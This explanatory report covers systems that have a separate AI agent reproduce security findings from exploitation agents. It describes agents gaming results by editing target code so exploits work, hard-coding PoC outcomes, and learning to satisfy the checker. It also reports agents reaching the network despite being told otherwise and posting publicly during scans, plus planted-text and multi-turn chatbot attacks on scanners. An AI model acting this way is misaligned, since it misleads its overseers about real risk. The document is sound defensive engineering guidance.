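# Independent verification of AI-generated security findings: why the reproduction agent is kept apart from the exploitation agents

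## What a security finding claims and how it can be wrong

In independent verification of AI-generated security findings, one AI agent searches a program for flaws and reports what it finds. A second agent tries to reproduce each reported failure without seeing how the first reached its conclusion. Companies have adopted this method because agents now report flaws faster than people can check them, and many of the reports are wrong. The reports can be wrong in several ways, and a second agent is better at catching some of these errors than others.

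The CVE Program runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, the bodies that assign catalogue numbers should not count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. For example, a rounding bug in a calculator is a vulnerability only if it lets somebody read, change or block something they should not be able to.

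A candidate finding is a report that nobody has checked yet. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on building web exploits that others can verify, treats whatever a language model reports as a potential vulnerability until something confirms it. A vulnerability is usually confirmed with a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input, script or test meant to show that the vulnerability is real. A PoC may only crash the program, whereas an exploit uses the vulnerability to get something an attacker wants, such as access to a machine.

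The exploitation agent, which searches for vulnerabilities, can be quite simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used at Anthropic. The researchers start a container, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access and with the program and its source code inside. They give the model a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to confirm or reject the guess, adding debugging code where that helps. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a proof of concept (PoC) and the steps to reproduce it. To cover many files, the model first ranks them by how likely they are to hold interesting bugs, and many copies run at once, each on a different file.

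Most of the work is repeatedly forming a hypothesis about a bug and running code to test it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes running the same model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. The model wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, compiled it and ran it. If the program did not fail as expected, the model read the result, changed its hypothesis and tried again.

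Running code can also show that a bug is more dangerous than it looked in the source. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged one memory overflow in the FreeBSD operating system unexploitable from its source code, because compilers normally add a protection against that kind of attack. The agent's working exploit showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code.

### The claims inside a finding

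A finding looks like one claim, but it contains at least four. Suppose an agent reports that any visitor to a photo-sharing site can read private files on the server by asking for a picture under a doctored file name. The report is right only if all of the following hold:

1. The flaw exists: the code opens whatever file the name points to, without checking that the file is a picture.
2. An attacker can reach it: a request from outside arrives at that code with the doctored name intact.
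3. Triggering it has the stated effect: the server sends back the contents of the file.
4. The effect crosses a security boundary: the visitor had no right to see that file.

In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, Sims, who teaches at the security training organisation SANS, asks testers for much the same list, plus evidence that the fix works. Sims calls an untested report a "lead" and wants leads kept apart from validated findings. For example, a model may report a serious flaw because a server fetches a web address on a user's behalf. Sims would want to see the server fetch something the attacker should not be able to reach.

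The boundary claim differs from the others because the program's output cannot establish it. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, Microsoft describes a security boundary as a separation between parts of a system that have different levels of trust. A boundary separates one user's files from another user, and another separates the kernel, the core of the operating system, from ordinary programs. There is no boundary between an administrator and the kernel, because an administrator can already switch off the security features. The same interference with the kernel is therefore a breach when an ordinary user causes it but not when an administrator does.

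Dolan-Gavitt's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes a case much like the photo-site example. Many web applications for home storage devices intentionally let their users read any file on the machine. A test that retrieves a file would succeed on such a device just as it would on the flawed photo site, and we can tell the two apart only by knowing what the designers intended.

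Cloudflare reports that models did better when it asked them whether code was buggy and whether an outsider could reach the bug as two narrower questions instead of one combined question. It gives no figures for the improvement. Even if each of the four claims in a finding is likely to be true, there can be a substantial chance that at least one is false. If each claim held 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold in about 66% of reports.

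### Four ways to fail

Some findings are wrong about what the code does. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that filter out false alarms, gives an example from a benchmark of small test programs. A language model flagged an SQL injection, a flaw in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, because a variable could take its value from a browser cookie, which an attacker controls. But the program used the cookie's value only if (7 × 18) + 106 was 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the variable always held fixed text that an attacker could not change. An agent that worked out the condition dismissed the alarm.

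Errors of this sort in full-sized projects often come from not seeing enough of the program. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale (2026)* sorts 5,896 false positives by cause, and one of the main causes, for both AI and traditional tools, is missing context between functions. A function that copies data without checking its length looks dangerous on its own, but it may be harmless if every function that calls it already checks the length.

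A finding can also describe the code correctly but fail because an attacker can't reach the flaw, or because the flaw lies outside the threat model, the statement of who the attacker is and what they control. A bug in a shared library is no use to an attacker if no program that uses the library passes outside input to it. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, lists many real bugs that the kernel's developers do not count as vulnerabilities. One is a crash caused by mounting a maliciously crafted disk image, because mounting a disk already requires administrator rights. Others are faults that appear only when debugging features are on, and anything done by the root user, who has full control of the machine. The developers still want reports of these where the kernel could do better, but as ordinary bugs.

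Reporters often mistake regular bugs for security bugs, and did so before AI. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* guide, most reports to the kernel's security team are regular bugs that people misfiled because they did not know the threat model. In the patch *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) proposed spelling out the distinction, citing a rise in reports from automated tools. An agent can misunderstand the threat model more completely than a person would. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) mentions findings such as "if a user has database write access, they can write to the database". Cloudflare now makes an agent name the attacker and the boundary before it can file a finding.

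In May 2026 the developers of the file-transfer program curl received an AI-generated report, made with Claude Mythos Preview, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team spent some hours reviewing the five and kept one, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The sample is small, but these errors remained even though the model had rechecked the source code for every candidate before recording it. Running the code would probably not have ruled out the three documented shortcomings either, since documented behaviour shows up on every run.

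A finding can also be wrong because it rests on a result that does not repeat. A common test for SQL injection sends a request that should make the database pause and times the reply. If the reply takes five seconds, the attacker's command may have run, or the server may have been busy. Dolan-Gavitt's company XBOW, which builds attacking agents to test software, therefore asks the agent for two requests, one that should cause a one-second pause and another that should cause a five-second pause. Code with no AI in it then replays both and measures the difference. For another type of flaw, which depends on a web page changing in response to a request, the XBOW checker first sends a plain request ten times and discards whatever varies on its own.

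The most awkward findings are bugs the agent itself created. Cloudflare reports that an agent will edit the source code to make its exploit work, then report the resulting bug. The evidence can look sound because the PoC does make the program fail, but only in the agent's altered copy, which nobody else runs. Repeating the test in the same folder would give the same result, so Cloudflare requires each PoC to be a test that runs against the original code.

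An agent can appear to exploit a flaw without touching the target. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of AI-written proofs of concept (PoCs), records some that had the expected result hard-coded and others that recreated the flaw in the agent's own helper code. This can also happen by mistake. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that seemed to have read the target system's password file but had read its own because of a misplaced quotation mark.

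### False, or only unreproduced

A false positive is a reported finding that is not a real vulnerability, whereas an unreproduced finding is one that nobody has managed to repeat and may still be true. The tester may have the wrong software version or settings, or may lack the right kind of machine. Cloudflare's agents can request missing tools, and one asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a PoC from start to finish. Until it had that machine, the failure to confirm was not evidence for or against the bug. Cloudflare has a separate category, "Needs repro", for plausible findings that a person has to reproduce before anyone trusts them.

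Some real flaws are also intermittent. In a race condition, for instance, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose a PoC for such a flaw works on one run in ten, and the runs are independent. The chance that ten runs all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It takes 44 runs to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 1%. A reproduction agent that gives up after three tries will reject many real race conditions along with the false findings caused by busy servers.

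Software maintainers do keep these verdicts apart. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, not all of them about security. They recorded "incorrect claims", "unreproducible", "expected behavior" and "out of scope" as separate reasons for rejection, and allowed one report to have several. Among rejected reports, incorrect claims were about 14 percentage points more common in those of AI-discovered bugs than in those with no known AI involvement. But maintainers had not rejected most reports of AI-discovered bugs. About 62% had no clear verdict, and the share declared invalid was not significantly higher than for other reports. Liu and colleagues think many of the undecided reports describe subtle or theoretical flaws that need more investigation. Counting them all as false would make the agents look much worse than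 the evidence supports, and counting them all as true would be just as unjustified.

Cloudflare also has a blunter rule of treating a finding without a working PoC as fake. The rule is defensible as a way to ration engineers' time, but a flaw can be real even if nobody has written a PoC for it. *Ulysses* examined a sample of published advisories, which describe flaws already accepted as real, and found that roughly half came without any demonstration that the flaw was exploitable.

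### Why even a good agent reports mostly false findings

Vulnerabilities are rare compared with the places where one might be, which lowers the quality of reports more than one might expect. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 locations that an agent could flag, of which 20 are vulnerable. The agent flags 90% of the vulnerable locations and 10% of the rest. Most people would call this agent accurate.

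| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not vulnerable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The agent's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it reports, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. Someone who works through the whole list will discard five or six false findings for each real one. In general, if a fraction *p* of locations is vulnerable, and the agent flags a fraction *r* of those and a fraction *f* of the others,

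precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* this small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to about 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 10% of healthy locations to 1% would increase it to about 65%.

In the Black Hat talk, Dolan-Gavitt applied this base-rate argument to AI bug finding, using a medical test as an example. The test is right 99% of the time, whether or not a person has the disease, and one person in 10,000 has it. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Dolan-Gavitt concluded that a test for something very rare has to be extremely accurate, or nearly all its positive results will be false.

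In Cloudflare's experience, a model asked to find bugs reports them whether or not the code has any, and its tentative findings far outnumber its solid ones. This problem nearly disappears when there is a reliable oracle, meaning a rule or program that decides whether a test run showed the vulnerability. For memory errors, the oracle is AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues say they sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs, found by an earlier model, and all were real. They also say they lose this near-perfect check with logic bugs, where the program does nothing forbidden at the machine level but lets in someone it should have kept out.

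Where there is no such oracle, the obvious way to filter out the 98 false findings is a second check. The agent that wrote the report could do it, but with the same reading of the code and the same idea of the attacker, and it might work in the same folder of edited files. What is gained by having a different agent, kept apart from the first, reproduce the failure?

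## How the reproduction agent is kept separate

Suppose a company's website lets customers upload invoices in an old file format. Each file begins with a header that gives the length of the first record. An exploitation agent studies the parser, the code that interprets these files, and suspects that it copies the number of bytes stated in the header without checking how many the file contains. The agent makes a 60-byte file whose header gives a much larger length. The parser crashes, and the agent reports that any customer can bring down the invoice service with one upload.

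By then the agent has been working for two hours. Its folder holds a copy of the parser rebuilt with debugging output and a small program that feeds files straight into it. To save time, the agent switched off a check in the upload code that rejects files shorter than the length given in their headers, and never switched it back on. A second agent working in the same folder would see the same crash and confirm the report.

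### From report to verdict

Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide based on work with security teams, calls for the checker to run in a fresh container and share no files or conversation history with the agent that found the flaw. The checker receives only the codebase and either the PoC or the written finding.

In the invoice case, the exploitation agent hands over the 60-byte file, the command that uploads it and a short claim. The claim names the function at fault, the attacker (any customer with an account) and the expected result (a crash). The reproduction agent doesn't get the conversation, the exploitation agent's abandoned guesses, the debugging build or the edited upload code. Its copy of the source comes from the company's repository. It needs the source to look for protections that the exploitation agent overlooked, such as an earlier check in the program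 or a login requirement, and to find out whether anything calls the faulty code.

The written finding can expose the reproduction agent to the exploitation agent's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the exploitation agent fill in a structured report, and the example fields include a rationale. Sharing the whole report would reveal the argument for believing the finding, which the separation rule is meant to withhold. Leaving out the rationale would be safer, but a finding without a proof of concept needs some explanation so that the reproduction agent knows what to try.

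Ordinary code can do the first check. At Cloudflare, a program confirms that the files and paths in the finding exist and that the test and proposed patch can be parsed as code. An AI agent examines the finding only after it passes these checks.

The clean environment takes more work. Anthropic advises giving it network access only during setup, while someone downloads the dependencies, builds the program, and runs the existing tests. They then save a snapshot, remove network access, and start every later run from that snapshot. The snapshot should pin the exact version of the code, each dependency, and the build commands. One team learned this when a scan flagged a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one in use. An engineer caught the mistake by reading the transcript. The team now builds containers that match production,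 so both agents test what an attacker would face.

The test copy has to match the real service in more than version numbers. If it lacks a database that the real service relies on, some real bugs will never appear, and if it lacks the real service's firewall, the agents will report attacks that the firewall already blocks.

In the invoice case, the reproduction agent starts from the snapshot and uploads the 60-byte file through the ordinary upload page. The service rejects the file because the length check is still on in this copy. The agent reads the upload code, tries several variants of the file and can't get past the check. It then passes the file directly to the parser, which crashes. The parser does have the flaw, but a customer apparently can't reach it.

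Neo, a system from the security company ProjectDiscovery, can return four verdicts rather than a simple yes or no. "Confirmed" means that the checker reproduced the vulnerability with its own evidence. "False positive" means that it could not reproduce the vulnerability and found the claim to be wrong, for a documented reason. "Needs retry" means that something in the environment, such as a failed login, spoiled the test. "Informational" means that the finding is accurate but not exploitable in context, as with the invoice parser.

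Cloudflare's *security-audit-skill*, the published set of agent instructions from which the company's harness grew, marks each finding as confirmed, rejected or "needs_validation". A finding marked "needs_validation" must name the exact unresolved fact. For instance, it might depend on whether another of the company's services, whose code is not in the repository, sends files to the same parser without a length check. The finding would then wait for somebody to look at that service.

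The security scanner in pwnkit's *Blind Verification* has only two verdicts, true positive and false positive, and drops every finding its checker does not confirm. That keeps the report short, but it treats unreproduced findings as false. Anthropic warns against this. OpenAI's *Security Validation*, a set of instructions for its Codex coding agent, also warns against it when a finding fails to reproduce because of a setup error or a missing dependency.

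A check can also fail unnoticed. Cloudflare found that a temporary error at the model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text, so the coordinating program records the task as finished. If that happened to a reproduction agent, an empty run would look like a failed attempt to reproduce the finding.

### Why the finder should not check its own work

Anthropic's first reason for using a separate checker is that an agent asked to find and verify vulnerabilities in the same step can censor itself and leave out real ones. Anthropic says that its own discovery agents, when also asked to verify, filtered out true positives that a separate verification step would have confirmed. The guide doesn't give a count.

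*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that look for memory errors, gives an example of how this might happen. A program that reads scientific data files reserves memory for a list of *n* items at 8 bytes each, then writes *n* items into it. If *n* is large enough, 8*n* no longer fits in a 64-bit number and wraps round to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The coding agent Claude Code found the right lines in the source, but it rejected the bug because the amount of memory reserved and the number of items written both came from *n*, and it concluded that they would always match. Zheng and colleagues' system ran the program instead, and a memory checker reported the bad write.

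When a separate agent checks the findings, the exploitation agent can report a suspicion without being sure of it. Anthropic wants discovery to aim for recall, reporting even unlikely candidates, and verification to aim for precision.

Anthropic also argues for withholding the first agent's reasoning even after the work is split, because a checker that reads it may simply agree instead of testing the claim. In the invoice case, two hours of notes about a parser that doesn't check its header would make the crash seem expected, and the reproduction agent might never check whether the upload code lets such a file through.

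### What can be separated

Conversation history is the easiest thing to separate, because a new agent starts without any. Systems differ in whether each finding gets its own checker. ProjectDiscovery starts one verifier per finding and runs up to five at once, and Cloudflare's published instructions also call for a new verifier for each candidate. pwnkit gives a single agent a list of all the findings, with a budget of four turns per finding and at least ten in total. That agent's conversation doesn't include the attacker's reasoning, but it does include the findings it has already checked, and a run of false ones could make it quicker to dismiss the next.

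Google's *Mantis Skills*, a free set of instructions for building such systems, defines separate roles for finding, reviewing and reproducing vulnerabilities. A beginner runs them in turn by typing each role's command into one coding agent. Separate roles do not guarantee that the reproducer starts with an empty conversation, so anyone who wants that separation should check that the agent starts a new one at each stage.

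Files need stricter rules because an agent can change them without reporting it. In Cloudflare's *Security Audit*, the main document of its published instructions, each agent can write only to its own scratch folder. The target's source code is read-only, so if a build has to write files next to the source, the agent makes a disposable copy in its scratch folder. Only the coordinating agent, called the parent, writes the shared records.

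After every process in the sandbox has stopped, Cloudflare has trusted code copy the PoC out of the scratch folder, using a list of expected files drawn up beforehand. The code refuses links to other files, files above a size limit, and files that change during copying. Without these rules, the 60-byte invoice could be a link to something the exploitation agent can still edit, and the file the checker tested might not be the file in the report.

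Separate folders don't help if both agents test the same running service. Suppose the exploitation agent's earlier uploads left a damaged record in the invoice database, and the service now crashes on every upload. A reproduction agent that used the same service would blame the crash on the 60-byte file. If it starts a new copy from the snapshot instead, the damaged record won't be there.

A fresh start can also remove something the attack needs. pwnkit tests AI chatbots as well as websites, and its documentation describes an attack that worked only because eight earlier messages had weakened the chatbot's defences. The checker sends only the last message, so the attack fails and pwnkit discards the finding as false. The handover left out the earlier messages, which a real attacker could also send. A PoC that contains every step an attacker would take fixes this.

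Using a different model for the check is meant to keep the checker from sharing the first model's blind spots. In May 2026, Cloudflare said the validator in its harness ran on a different model from the agents that hunt for bugs. In its June account, the change of model comes later in the process, between the discovery system and the validation system that receives its output. Cloudflare also wants to be able to swap models as they come and go, so that it does not depend on one supplier.

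Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that search the company's own code. MDASH deliberately mixes models. A leading model does the hardest reasoning, smaller and cheaper models debate findings in bulk, and another leading model gives a separate opinion. Microsoft treats a finding as more credible when the agent arguing against it can't refute it. How much more credible the finding is depends on how often that agent refutes false ones.

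Some companies use the same model throughout. In *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues describe a newer Cloudflare service for customers and name one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, for mapping the code, hunting for bugs and validating them. Cloudflare staff provide a check that doesn't depend on the model by validating its output before a customer sees it.

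Different instructions can separate two agents that run the same model. Anthropic tells the checker to assume each finding is a false positive and to look for reasons it is wrong. ProjectDiscovery's verifiers start from the same assumption. Cloudflare found that having two agents deliberately disagree worked much better than telling one agent to be careful, but it gives no figures for this comparison.

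A checker with such instructions may throw out real findings, which is the harm that led Anthropic to split the work. To guard against this, Anthropic gives the checker clear criteria for a true positive. For the invoice parser, the criterion might be that AddressSanitizer reports a memory error in the parser after an upload through the ordinary page. If that happens, the checker must confirm the finding, however suspicious it is. Microsoft instead uses agents that argue for each finding as well as against it.

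The last thing to separate is the authority to file findings. Cloudflare's validator cannot file its own. Suppose the reproduction agent fails to crash the invoice service but notices a possible flaw in the code that sends receipts. If it could file that flaw, it would be acting as a second exploitation agent, and its finding would be unchecked. The same problem arises when a checker corrects a report so heavily that it becomes a different claim. Under Cloudflare's published instructions, such a replacement goes to another independent agent.

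Some systems let the verification agent file confirmed reports, which is a smaller power than adding new findings. Neo's verification agent creates the entries in the customer's issue tracker. pwnkit's checker has a tool for saving findings, but it is meant to use it only to confirm existing ones with fresh evidence. Google instead asks a human security expert to verify every finding before anyone reports it.

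Ordinary code can limit a checker's authority more reliably than instructions can. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives an example that does not hide the earlier reasoning from the checker. Specialist agents assess the results of conventional scanners, and a reviewing agent called the independent validator receives their conclusions and is instructed to treat them as hypotheses. The validator has no tools and can't run anything. If a specialist has recorded a missing fact that could change the verdict, the surrounding program keeps the finding off the confirmed list, regardless of the validator's conclusion.

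In one of OpenAI's examples, a program read login tokens without checking their signatures. The program had also called another service to verify the tokens, but that service's code was not among the files under review, so the finding stayed in the "needs review" category. This rule stops the validator from confirming a finding by ignoring a gap in the evidence, but not from agreeing with a specialist who overlooked the gap.

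### Replaying a PoC or building a new one

A reproduction agent can run the PoC it receives or build a new one from the written claim. Replaying the PoC takes little work, but it only tests whether the file still crashes the program in a clean environment. That is enough to expose the edited upload code in the invoice case, but not a fault in the PoC itself, since a hard-coded result will appear in the fresh container too.

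To build a new PoC, the reproduction agent would read that the parser uses the length in the header without checking it, then make and upload its own malformed file. If the service crashes, the claim has held up without relying on the first agent's file. If it doesn't crash, we learn less, because the agent may have misunderstood the file format.

Microsoft met this difficulty with the Windows component that manages log files. Many findings there stopped looking interesting when somebody tried to make a log file that triggered them. The company wrote an add-on that encodes the layout of these files and the checks they must pass, and the agents use it to construct test files. In a separate benchmark, some of MDASH's otherwise sound reproductions failed because it had formatted the input for a different testing tool from the one the task expected.

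pwnkit mostly replays. Its checker sends the original payload again, or a close variant, and judges the new response. pwnkit calls this blind and compares it to double-blind peer review, but the checker also sees the response that the attacking agent received. That response is the evidence the first agent may have misread. The checker still has to obtain a new one, which limits the harm, but if the new response is ambiguous, the old one suggests how to read it.

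pwnkit also cuts the payload and the response to 500 characters each in the checker's prompt. That is probably enough for most messages to a chatbot, but a longer payload would arrive incomplete, and the attack could fail for a reason unrelated to the target. When no AI model is available for the check, pwnkit reproduces nothing and confirms a finding if two or more payloads from the same template worked the first time.

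In Mantis, the reproducer writes and runs its own PoC only after three earlier stages. Agents first consolidate duplicate findings, then Google's *mantis-review* (2026) checks them against the source code, and a critic removes those that would not matter in production. Google calls the reviewing agent an "Independent Validator", but it reads code and does not run the attack. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describe a fuller version of Mantis inside Google Cloud that runs such PoCs in an emulated environment before it alerts developers. This order saves money because reading code is cheaper than running attacks, but the reproducer never tests real findings that the reviewer has wrongly dismissed.

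ProjectDiscovery's verifiers can resend web requests recorded during the first agent's tests, with different contents or as a different user. Resending a request as a different user helps to test whether the effect crosses a security boundary. The verifiers also write a standalone PoC for each finding they confirm.

### Five systems compared

AWS Security Agent, from Amazon's cloud computing business, runs automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a running application. Its attacking agents write structured reports of candidate vulnerabilities. Fixed programs and other AI agents then try to exploit each candidate again. They require explicit proof of the kind set out in human experts' written descriptions of how real attacks behave.

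| System | What the checker receives | What the checker may do | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's harness | The finding, with its threat model, a PoC in the form of a test, and a proposed patch | Re-read the code, confirm the PoC on untouched source and try to disprove the claim; it cannot add findings | A second system, on a different model, checks the survivors against production and sends them to engineers |
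| pwnkit | The original payload and response, up to 500 characters of each, and the target's location | Send the payload or a close variant again and run scripts | The scanner reports confirmed findings and drops the rest |
| ProjectDiscovery's Neo | A judging agent reads the output and files of the first run, then delegates each claim to a verifier | Verifiers run commands, control a browser, resend recorded requests and write new PoCs | The verification agent files confirmed issues |
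| AWS Security Agent | A structured report with the type of flaw, the affected addresses, the evidence and technical context | Attempt the exploit again, through fixed programs and AI agents | The system scores validated findings for severity and reports them |
| Google's Mantis | A finding that has survived review and criticism | Write a PoC and run it in a container with no network | A human expert verifies the finding before anybody reports it |

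The degree of separation varies widely. AWS calls its validation independent but does not say what, if anything, it withholds from the validator, and a report with "exploitation evidence" and "technical context" could carry much of the first agent's thinking. Neo's judge reads everything the first agent left behind, so the independence of the check depends on the verifiers, which re-test each finding without relying on the original reasoning. ProjectDiscovery's two descriptions of Neo don't quite agree on what the verification agent does. In one, it can't run anything and only judges, while in the other it has full access to the sandbox. The difference matters because a judge that can't run anything has to get its evidence from another agent.

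An agent can be kept separate from the finder and still know the target well. Cloudflare's second system searches the company's wiki, work tickets and configuration files to learn how a service really runs, so its agent may know far more than the hunter did. The agent can use that knowledge to determine things no PoC can show, such as whether the invoice service is even in use.

### When results flow back to the finder

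A strict one-way handover wastes information. In the invoice case, the reproduction agent found that the upload code rejects files shorter than the length stated in their headers. If the exploitation agent isn't told about this check, its later findings may fail on it too.

Several systems therefore use the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. Neo can order another round of testing when the first was incomplete or when a finding needs a different approach. The agents in the new round read the earlier verifier's log, which records what it tried and what failed. The feedback stage in Cloudflare's harness collects validation failures, suspiciously short runs and repeated misses, and rewrites the instructions of hunter agents that haven't started yet. A Google Cloud agent studies the logs after each job and stores the successful approaches, which later agents receive in their context.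 Betz and Shah say this has made the company's vulnerability fixing more successful and more efficient.

The exploitation agent may get better at satisfying the checker without getting better at finding vulnerabilities. Suppose the checker rejects the invoice report with the note "no memory error observed". The agent might then submit a new version with a test that calls the parser directly, using a length that no upload could produce. The parser crashes, AddressSanitizer reports a memory error, and a checker that looks only for that error accepts the finding, even though customers still can't crash the service.

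A feedback stage that rewrites instructions until fewer findings fail will keep any wording that gets findings through, whether it makes them better or only more persuasive. This can happen without anyone intending it or retraining the model. Neither Cloudflare nor ProjectDiscovery reports testing whether its own system has this problem. A falling rejection rate would not be enough to tell, because rejections also fall when findings improve. Cloudflare does test each change of instructions on a held-out repository, but it measures how many combinations of code area and attack type the agents cover, which is little evidence of whether their findings are true.

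It matters whether feedback describes the software, as in "The upload code rejects short files," or the checker, as in "The checker requires a memory error." Feedback about the software helps an agent look elsewhere. An earlier version of Cloudflare's feedback stage sent back only facts about the software. When an attacker could reach a flaw in a shared library through some other program, the harness created a new hunting task for that program. It also helps to keep one checker out of the feedback loop. Cloudflare's later validation system can serve as that checker, because the feedback stage rewrites instructions in response to the first validator's rejections.

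In Veritas, Zheng and colleagues make the loop safer by keeping it among the three agents that test a claim, separate from the stage that makes it. A planning agent decides where to watch the program and what would confirm the claim. A second agent runs the program in a debugger and checks that any crash matches the claim in location and cause. If the evidence is insufficient, a third agent reruns the same PoC and observes more of the program, and the planner uses the results to design the next test. The loop ends when the agents confirm the claim, rule it out or reach a fixed number of attempts.

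Veritas uses feedback to improve the test, not to change the claim. The agents can recover from a badly chosen breakpoint or a missing input, but they can't replace a failed claim with a different one that happens to pass. The drawback is that the stage that makes claims gets no feedback on its mistakes. The checking also isn't blind, because the planner reads the full report from the earlier stage. Veritas guards against simple agreement with the report by requiring the program to misbehave in the way the report describes.

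Feedback can mislead checkers as well. OpenAI's validation instructions let the checker read a file of past false positives and the reasons for rejecting them. The checker may dismiss a matching finding only if the old reason still holds for the current code. In the invoice case, a rejection based on the length check should no longer apply once somebody removes that check.

Google plans for Mantis to change the finder's instructions automatically whenever the critic keeps catching the same mistake. Google wants a human to approve every such change, because an attacker could plant text in a file under review that causes the system to ignore a whole class of vulnerability in every later scan.

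### Protecting the evidence and protecting other systems

Engineers use "isolation" for two different aims. One is to protect the evidence by keeping the exploitation agent's files, reasoning and side effects out of the second test. The other, usually called sandboxing, is to protect other machines, accounts and people from the agents and their exploits.

A system can contain harmful code without keeping the evidence sound, or the reverse. If both agents work in one folder on a locked-down virtual machine, they can't harm the company's network, but the edited upload code will still fool the reproduction agent. If they work in separate folders on an engineer's laptop, the evidence may be sound, but a PoC that goes wrong could delete the engineer's files.

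Anthropic describes two incidents that show why the outer barrier must be enforced by more than a prompt. One team's prompt told a model that it had no network access, but it did, and the model discovered that it could download from the code-hosting site GitHub. Another team saw an agent reply publicly to a GitHub issue during a scan. Neither agent was malicious. Anthropic accepts an ordinary container for an agent that only reads code, but recommends running the target and its PoCs in a virtual machine with no route to production systems, because a virtual machine provides a stronger barrier. The agents should never have access to passwords or keys.

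Google tells its agents to run generated code only in containers with networking disabled, but warns that they may skip this step by mistake. It therefore recommends running the whole suite inside a dedicated virtual machine that the agents can't escape. Cloudflare's published instructions forbid running any of the target's code unless the operating system enforces limits on network access, writing, memory and time. If any of these limits is missing, the agent must leave the finding as "needs_validation" and name the missing limit.

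Some measures both prevent harm and keep the test reliable. Cutting off the network stops an exploit from reaching a stranger's server and stops an agent from quietly downloading the wrong version of a library. Using a read-only copy of the source protects the company's code from damage and prevents tampering with the test.

But the two aims can also conflict. Some vulnerabilities produce no visible response, and the only sign of them is that the target contacts an outside address. Neo's verifiers test for these by registering an address, sending the payload and waiting for the target to contact it. In a container with no network, the target can't reach the address, so a real vulnerability looks like a false positive. Cloudflare's instructions allow a private network inside the sandbox, where a test can have its own client and server. This should be enough for some of these cases.

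A sandbox failure can also be mistaken for evidence. Cloudflare's hunters crash programs inside their own small sandbox. When the whole harness ran inside a Docker container, that inner sandbox silently failed to start until the engineers turned off two of the container's security restrictions. An agent whose sandbox never starts has run no test, but a system that records only success or failure would count the finding as unreproduced.

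## Why separation should make errors less likely to coincide

In the invented example of 1,000 code locations, the exploitation agent reported 18 real vulnerabilities and 98 false ones. A second agent improves that list only if it rejects many of the 98. Its accuracy on code in general matters less, because the 98 are pieces of harmless code that the exploitation agent has already misread, and whatever confused that agent may also confuse the second.

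### The arithmetic of a second check

The odds that a finding is real are the number of real findings divided by the number of false ones, which here is 18 to 98. If we keep only the findings that a checker accepts, the odds change by a simple rule:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (*t* / *f*)

Here *t* is the share of real findings that the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of false findings it accepts. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, applies this rule to chains of AI checkers and argues that *f* must be measured on the first agent's own errors. A checker may be excellent at spotting errors planted in a benchmark and still accept most of the errors it receives in actual use.

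Suppose the checker accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first agent's. When it accepts a finding, the odds that the finding is real rise ninefold. If the checker instead makes many of the same mistakes as the first agent, it might still accept 90% of the real findings but also half of the false ones. Its acceptance would then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.8.

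| | Before the check | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real findings left | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| False findings left | 98 | 9.8 | 49 |
| Precision | 16% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% | 81% |

Recall falls by nine percentage points in both cases, because the checker rejects 1.8 of the 18 real findings. It can't offset this loss by finding the two vulnerabilities the exploitation agent missed, because it isn't given them to check. A team whose checker shares the exploitation agent's errors therefore loses as many real findings as a team with an independent checker, but removes far fewer false ones.

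An ordinary accuracy test would not tell these two checkers apart. Let *a* be the probability that the first agent wrongly flags a harmless location, and *b* the probability that the checker would wrongly accept a harmless location, whether or not the first agent flagged it. Let *r* be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce. Then

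P(both err) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. With *a* and *b* both 0.1, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09*r*. If *r* is 0, both agents err on 1% of the 980 harmless locations, or 9.8 of them. If both err on 49 locations, or 5%, *r* is about 0.44.

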